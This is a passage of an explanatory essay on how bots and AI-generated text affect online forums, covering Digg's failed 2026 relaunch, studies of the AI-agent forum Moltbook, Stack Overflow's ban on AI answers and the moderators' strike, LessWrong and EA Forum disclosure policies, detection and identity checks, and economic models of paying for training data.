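Digg, a site where members share and vote on links, was very popular in the 2000s before rivals overtook it. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with a co-founder of Reddit. Their new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March.

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots. In a letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, he wrote that spammers arrived within hours, having noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried its own tools and outside ones, but still couldn't trust that the votes and comments came from real people.

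Mezzell also said the company had underestimated how strongly network effects hold people on established sites such as Reddit (TechSpot, 2026). He called competing with them as a mere alternative "a race we were never going to win". This second explanation matters because it is less flattering to the company than a bot attack of unprecedented size, which could be put down to bad luck. A shortage of interested people would suggest that the product itself had failed.

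The two problems also make each other worse. The same number of bots does more damage to a new site, where they make up a larger share of the activity and few experienced members can report them. Visitors who find mostly spam then have even less reason to leave Reddit. To measure how much each problem contributed, we would need to know how many real people used Digg and how quickly they stopped using it, but the company had no reliable count if it couldn't tell its members from the bots.

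So Digg is weak evidence that bots can empty a healthy forum, because it never became one. It is better evidence that bots make it harder to start a forum, which would leave people unhappy with an existing forum with fewer places to go. Many of the bots may not have used language models, since fake votes don't need text. Digg came back in May as an aggregator of AI news, with other subjects to follow, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

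### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, looks like Reddit, but its members are AI agents. People set up the agents and give them instructions and a personality. Every few hours, a program prompts each agent to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days of the site's opening, the agents were debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion based on crustaceans, and newspapers around the world reported on it.

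People influenced much of the agents' activity on Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate this influence from the agents' own behaviour using the timing of their posts. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and one whose owner often intervenes should post less regularly. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li traced four of the six most famous phenomena to accounts with irregular timing, and none to a clearly autonomous account.

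The percentages are less reliable than they look, because a single interruption can change an agent's category. An agent that posts every four hours but has one gap of 44 hours among 20 gaps would score 1.45. Moltbook did shut down for about 44 hours that month, so the calculation has to exclude that gap to avoid misclassifying regular agents. In Li's main check, agents with irregular timing came back first after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect them by hand. This suggests that the owners were paying attention, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Li also found no clear connection between timing and promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the text. The conclusion about the famous posts is more secure, because Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had separately checked several of the most widely shared screenshots and either traced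 them to people's marketing accounts or found that the posts didn't exist.

Even allowing for this, discussion on Moltbook is very different from discussion on Reddit. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days got no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of popular templates. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), published in August, still describes mostly one-way comments, with much less back-and-forth than on Reddit, which suggests the problem was not just the opening rush.

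The table adds some direct comparisons. The distances in its last two rows measure how much two texts differ in meaning. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are typically about 0.89 apart.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of text by the most active 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Most posts and comments by one author in two weeks | 4,219 | 216 | Goyal and colleagues |
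| Share of words in posts that express emotion | 4.3% | 7.6% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Distance between one author's posts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 | Lai and colleagues |
| Distance from the most similar posts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 | Lai and colleagues |

The gap in language was largest in r/offmychest, a Reddit community where people unburden themselves. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that Moltbook's communities were less distinct in content than Reddit's, but Goyal and colleagues found that this difference disappeared when they looked only at agents that posted in a single community. The overlap seems to come mostly from the same agents posting across communities.

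The last two rows of the table come from Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, who collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to June 2026. They also found that an agent's posts became more alike over its first four weeks, by about 0.013 a week, while Reddit users' posts did not. The total increase by the fourth week, about 0.04, is small next to the gap of 0.30 between agents and Reddit users, so most of the sameness was there from the beginning. Nobody was retraining the models on Moltbook's posts, so the increase isn't model collapse. Some of the gap may come from the agents' instructions. One owner told his agent to write about the cost of food, then widened the subject to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things.

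Moltbook is therefore an imperfect preview of a forum that people have left. Its agents are openly agents, and most have no instructions to pass for Reddit users, so a bot hidden on an ordinary forum might write differently. Moltbook is more useful for what it suggests about how people keep a discussion varied. About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of its own posts and for their difference from other agents' posts. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that owners of the more varied agents tended to give them a wide range of material, including books and conversations about the owners' lives, and to change it when the agent started to repeat itself.

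Of the surveyed owners whose agents wrote more varied posts than the typical agent, 68.6% said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 38.9% of the others. The sample was small, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was one of many comparisons. How often owners changed their agent's setup made no clear difference. In communities with more of these unusual agents, the other agents' posts were more varied too. The unusual agents may have given the others something new to respond to, or their owners may have picked communities where the discussion was already livelier.

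## What forums and AI companies have tried

Each remedy that forums and AI companies have tried addresses only part of the loop. A ban on AI text may protect the people who still post, but it gives people who have switched to chatbots little reason to return. Licence fees can replace a forum's lost income without producing new answers.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it. People were flooding the site with them, and the moderators said that these answers "have a high rate of being incorrect", according to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022). The ban was still in force as of July 2026, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) applies it to all generative AI, even if a member writes an answer and only has a chatbot reword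 it.

A ban on AI answers saves moderators work because they can delete an answer because AI wrote it, without checking whether it is right. But they have to recognise the AI text. In June 2023, many moderators went on strike after the company limited how they could identify AI posts. They said that under these limits they could remove almost none.

The company was worried about wrong accusations. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community, told IT Brew (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023) that detection tools had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" and that suspensions of people with few or no earlier posts had risen sharply where moderators used them. Moderators replied that, on Stack Overflow at least, few or none of them had relied mainly on detectors. They also disagreed with the company about the size of the strike. The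 company put it at 22% of moderators, while a member called Mithical said that the 127 involved included most or all of the most active teams. Both claims could be true if a minority of moderators did most of the moderating.

The strike ended in August with a compromise. Stack Exchange withdrew the limits and agreed that moderators could act on one strong sign of AI writing or several weak ones, if they could name the signs when staff asked. The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request, because people who knew the signs could avoid them. Secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but it means members can't judge whether the signs are fair. One member complained that the company trusted moderators to handle spam and abuse without such conditions. Another pointed out that spam had noticeably increased while the volunteers' spam filter was offline during the strike, which shows how much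 a forum depends on unpaid work.

### What bans did to questions and answers

Other Stack Exchange communities adopted bans at different times, and some never did, so communities with and without bans can be compared. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied the period from ChatGPT's release to early April 2023, by which time 18 communities had a ban. They matched 15 of these with 85 similar communities that had no ban and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

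The bans seem to have reduced AI text. A detector flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-generated. The rate was similar at first in communities with and without bans, but it then fell sharply in those with bans and rose slightly in the others.

Questions rose by about 13% after a ban, with a rough 95% range of 4% to 25%. The number of answers per question didn't clearly change, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Because there were more questions, the number of quickly accepted answers fell proportionally less, by roughly a tenth. Some of that loss may not matter, since an asker can accept a fluent AI answer that is wrong.

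Both effects were concentrated in communities about subjects such as language, culture and the arts, where the number of questions rose by about 25% and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that people asking about these subjects care more about hearing from a human, and that contributors had found it easy to produce acceptable AI answers to subjective questions. They report no effect in technical and scientific communities, but their estimate for questions there is compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 24% rise.

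These results don't show what the ban did to Stack Overflow. No community in the matched sample had more than about 525 questions in a week, while Stack Overflow was getting around 25,000. In a typical community in the study, a 13% rise meant about two more questions a week. Four months is also too short to show whether the newcomers stayed or grew tired of waiting for answers.

*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with the Reddit community r/AskProgramming. After Stack Overflow banned AI text, its answers became longer and more complex and got more upvotes, but the site had fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors. The ban began only days after ChatGPT came out, so the loss of posts should not be attributed to the ban. Burtch and colleagues found the same contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit and attributed it to ChatGPT. The evidence on answer quality is somewhat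 stronger, because *Unraveling the Impact* also included an experiment with 440 people, in which contributors made more effort to show their knowledge when a site restricted AI text.

### Who stands behind a claim

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has a more philosophical objection to AI text. Its moderators cite TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which argues that AI text fails readers even if a person would have written the same words.

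Readers can't check most of what they read on a forum, so they have to rely on the writer. A person who makes a claim implicitly promises that they have good reason to believe it and will answer questions about it, and they stake some of their reputation on it. Readers remember who was right about what, and they can trace a claim back to whoever saw the event. In TsviBT's example, Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but if both are repeating what Eve told them, there is only one witness.

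The same can happen with advice about Larder, the invented software library that deleted Ines's data. Tom has two pieces of evidence if two members recommend a setting because each tried it, but he may have none if both pasted in a chatbot's answer, and neither could tell him from experience what the setting does.

TsviBT also argues that there is little reason to post AI text. If it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't checked, they shouldn't post it. If they have checked it, they have learned enough to write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, it has little to offer. The second claim doesn't always hold, because someone can understand something thoroughly and still write badly, especially in a foreign language.

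A common reply is that anonymous human posts have the same defect. Readers don't know who wrote them or whether the writer was sincere, and may never get an answer to a question. TsviBT responds that an anonymous person might still answer, and that their experience shows in what they write. That is true, but it makes the difference between human and AI posts one of degree. A pseudonymous member with ten years of posts has far more reputation to lose than a stranger who posts once and disappears. By this measure, a member who tests a chatbot's fix and promises to answer questions about it is also more accountable than the stranger.

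The argument is also weaker for claims that readers can check themselves. For example, readers don't need to trust the author of a proof that a computer has verified. The argument is strongest for reports of personal experience.

### Labels, and who decides what counts as AI text

LessWrong used to require authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, to check every claim, and to avoid a chatbot's typical style. The moderators admit that the style rule amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on established ones.

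Under a new policy in early 2026, authors may include AI text if they put it in a marked block that names the model. The rule also covers human writing that a model substantially revised, but not light editing, research help or code. Software rejects posts whose unmarked text scores too high on an AI-text detector. This check now applies to established members too, and the moderators have lowered the score that triggers rejection.

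Authors objected that light editing is hard to distinguish from substantial editing. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, described dictating a draft, having a model tidy it in Nanda's style, and then editing the result. Nanda read the policy as requiring the label on several widely read posts written this way, and readers might take the label as a warning to skip them. The moderators answered that the posts were fine and that the detector gave all of them a score of zero. The exchange showed that authors can't easily predict from the written rule what the moderators will accept. When Nanda proposed letting authors vouch for AI-assisted text, a moderator replied that even respected members often misjudge whether such text expresses what they mean.

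The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had edited them heavily and agreed with every word. In July 2026 the moderators dropped self-disclosure. A detector made by Pangram now sorts posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written, and authors can dispute the result. The moderators set the bands so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. They call the detector remarkably accurate, but give no error rate for their own forum.

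Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes a rule based on quality. People could post AI text as an example of a model's output, but otherwise they would have to improve it until it was worth reading and training on. This would let a member use a chatbot to explain a bug they found themselves. However, moderators would have to judge whether each post was good enough, which a ban spares them from doing.

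### Detectors and identity checks

Large platforms have too many posts for people to read, so they rely on software. *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) covers Reddit's plan to use AI against AI. Reddit reportedly blocks 23 million views of spam a day. This figure is hard to interpret because it could mean 23,000 posts that 1,000 people each would have seen, or 2.3 million posts that ten people each would have seen. It also leaves out the spam that Reddit missed, and much of what it counts may not be AI text.

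Reddit also introduced human verification in 2026 for accounts it suspects of being automated. If one operator runs hundreds of accounts, checking accounts makes more sense than checking posts, because a person has to pass the check for each account. Verification is also milder than a ban. Suppose that 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 accounts are bots, and that its software flags 80% of the bots and 1% of the people, which is 800 bots and 990 people. Banning every flagged account would remove more people than bots, but if most of the people pass a check, the forum keeps them.

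Those 990 people still give up some privacy. Some members use a pseudonym because they are writing about abuse, an illness or their employer. If a check connects the account to a face or an official document, a leak or a court order could reveal who they are. Cryptography can reduce the risk by letting an outside organisation confirm that a member is a real person without telling the forum who they are. Members would then have to trust that organisation, and people who lack the right documents or devices might not be able to join. The members most at risk from being identified might leave when asked to take the check, and the forum would count them as bots.

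Verification also doesn't stop a person who passes the check from pasting in AI text. Real people ran the secret AI accounts on r/changemyview, and the founder of PhysicsForums added the machine-written posts there. The member who gave Tom a nonexistent Larder setting may also be a well-meaning human. Identity checks can limit the kind of mass voting and bot networks that defeated Digg, but they can't show whether a person wrote an answer.

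Volunteers already do some of this checking by hand. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes Facebook group moderators who have to judge whether each person asking to join is genuine, while also handling the AI posts that fill many community moderators' queues.

### Who gets the money

In 2024, Reddit and Stack Overflow both sold Google and OpenAI access to their members' posts. In principle, such deals give a forum money to keep running and give AI companies a reason to want it to survive.

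The payments go to the companies that own the forums, and the people who wrote the posts generally get nothing. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) gives Reddit as an example of a platform where members must grant training rights to take part. Some Stack Overflow members deleted their answers in response to the OpenAI partnership, and the company banned them, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. The bans protected later readers from losing those answers, but they also showed members how little control they had over their own work.

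Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 95% between December 2024 and September 2026, despite its deal to license its archive. This shows that selling the archive isn't enough to keep people writing. The deal didn't necessarily make the decline worse, since questions might have fallen just as steeply without it.

A forum that restricts access to its data can lose tools that help run it. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* points out that when Reddit ended free access for outside software in 2023, it shut down apps that many moderators used because they had features Reddit's own apps lacked.

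Fono and colleagues warn that paying members directly, though it seems fairer, could weaken members' other reasons for helping, such as reputation and a sense of belonging. They also worry that a forum dependent on an AI company would gradually adopt the company's priorities. They support the first concern with research on rewards in other settings, but don't test either concern on a forum.

### When paying creators leads to more displacement

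Luo and colleagues model a marketplace like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also offers an AI system trained on them. In their model, two creators make work of different quality, and buyers differ in taste. A buyer can choose the creator closer to their taste or have the AI produce something that matches it exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's.

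A creator who can't cover her costs leaves, and the platform loses her training data. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the price of creators' work low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales. If it does pay, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs, so the platform can keep her data even if it raises the price of creators' work, which sends more buyers to the AI.

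The table shows one of the paper's examples. The two creators' work has a quality of 0.4 and 0.7, the AI's work has a quality of 0.55, and creators get 30% of the revenue they share with the platform.

| Outcome | No payment for data | Payment for data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sales by the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Sales by the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
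| Sales of AI work | 60% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the second column, yet it takes almost the whole market. Both creators earn more, but buyers as a group are worse off because creators' work now costs more.

The result depends on one platform selling both kinds of work and setting both prices. The platform must also need the creators' data and lose it when they leave. The AI has to be fairly easy to use, because in this example the weaker creator starts selling again once the effort of prompting reaches the equivalent of about 0.36 for a buyer. The result also depends on how the platform divides the money. An equal split keeps a displaced creator on the platform even if her data adds little, but a split based on how much each creator's data adds may not.

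Forums mostly don't meet these conditions. Reading a thread is usually free, so a forum can't send readers to a chatbot by raising the price of human answers, and members who leave usually can't take their old posts with them. Outside companies also run the main chatbots. But part of the logic may still apply. A forum that earns its money from data has less reason to make sure anyone reads its members' answers, as long as the members keep writing. Photographers might accept payment without an audience, but people who answer questions need somebody to ask them.

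Another model gives a more optimistic result for payment. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) finds that the right extra payments can encourage people to make more high-value work themselves, even if the platform can't tell AI content from human content. Creators in the model can make something that suits their own niche, at a cost, or use the AI's output for free. If the AI produces too much of some things and too little of others, posts in a neglected niche each get more attention. In one version of the payment formula, a post where demand is four times supply earns twice as much as one where the two are equal.

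Chaimanowong notes that paying by volume would do the opposite, because creators could collect a bigger share by submitting large amounts of AI content. Even the better scheme assumes that people who use AI make no real effort to direct it. On a forum, anyone can paste a neglected question into a chatbot and collect the reward for answering it. Payment would then have to depend on whether the answer worked, and somebody would need to check that.

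### Sending a forum the questions a model handles badly

Fono and colleagues propose an exchange without money. An AI company collects questions its model struggles with and sends some to a forum. The forum publishes those that suit its members, who answer them in public. The company gets new training data, and the forum gets interesting questions. The question Ines asked about Larder in a private chat could then reach the one person who knows the answer.

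The forum and the AI company want different questions, and neither wants to reveal how it chooses them. To see how well they could still cooperate, the researchers simulated a year of weekly exchanges using about 396,000 real questions from five Stack Exchange communities. Each week, the company could propose 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50.

The company's gain was measured by perplexity, on the theory that a model has more to learn from a question whose wording it predicts badly. The forum's gain was measured by the number of views. The two measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06, so the most useful questions for the company were not the most popular ones.

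The company does badly if it sends the questions with the highest perplexity, because the forum rejects too many of them. It does better if it ranks each question by its value multiplied by the chance that the forum will accept it, which the company estimates from the forum's earlier decisions. A question worth 60 with a 20% chance of acceptance scores 12, while one worth 40 with a 60% chance scores 24.

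The researchers compared the results with an ideal in which both sides shared everything they knew. The ranges cover three language models.

| Company's strategy | Company's share of its ideal benefit | Forum's share of its ideal benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 58–70% |

The percentages probably understate the benefits slightly, because the researchers compared each side's result with the best that any of several methods gave that side, and no single method gave both sides their best.

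The simulation shows that two secretive partners can find questions that score well on both measures. It doesn't show that the exchange would improve a model or revive a forum, because the researchers didn't retrain any model on the answers and no forum members took part. Perplexity also rises when a question is badly written. One of the questions with the highest perplexity and fewest views was titled "Elasticsearch Match Specified" and would probably teach a model very little. Views don't measure whether anybody can answer a question. All the questions came from people who had chosen to post them, and members might be less willing to help if they knew a company had sent the question.

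A real exchange would need the consent of chatbot users, whose questions may contain private details or their employer's code. Rival companies could also train on the public answers without sending any questions, the same problem that weakens the selective-response strategy. Fifty extra questions a week would increase Stack Overflow's total for September 2026 by more than a fifth, but they would help only if enough experts were still there to answer them.

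### Keeping old human text

Companies and archives can also preserve text from before chatbots became common, which can help prevent the damage from repeated training on synthetic text. Doing so is cheap because many copies already exist. But researchers need copies saved at the time, because posts can be backdated, as some were on PhysicsForums.

Newer text is harder to verify as human-written. Labels like LessWrong's could help dataset builders separate a member's own words from a model's, but only where members use them honestly. If a detector assigns the labels, they will include its mistakes.

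But an archive goes out of date, so it can't replace new discussion. The simulation by Fono and colleagues gives an idea of how quickly a forum's interests change. They trained a program to predict which questions would get many views. Given a popular question and an unpopular one, it at first ranked the popular one higher about 76% of the time. A year later, without retraining, it did so less than 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Retraining it on recent questions every three months kept the figure mostly between 65% and 70%.

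The researchers also picked five programming questions that ranked near the top for both perplexity and views. All five were about new AI tools, including one about an error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. An archive from 2022 couldn't have contained the answers, because the tools came out later.
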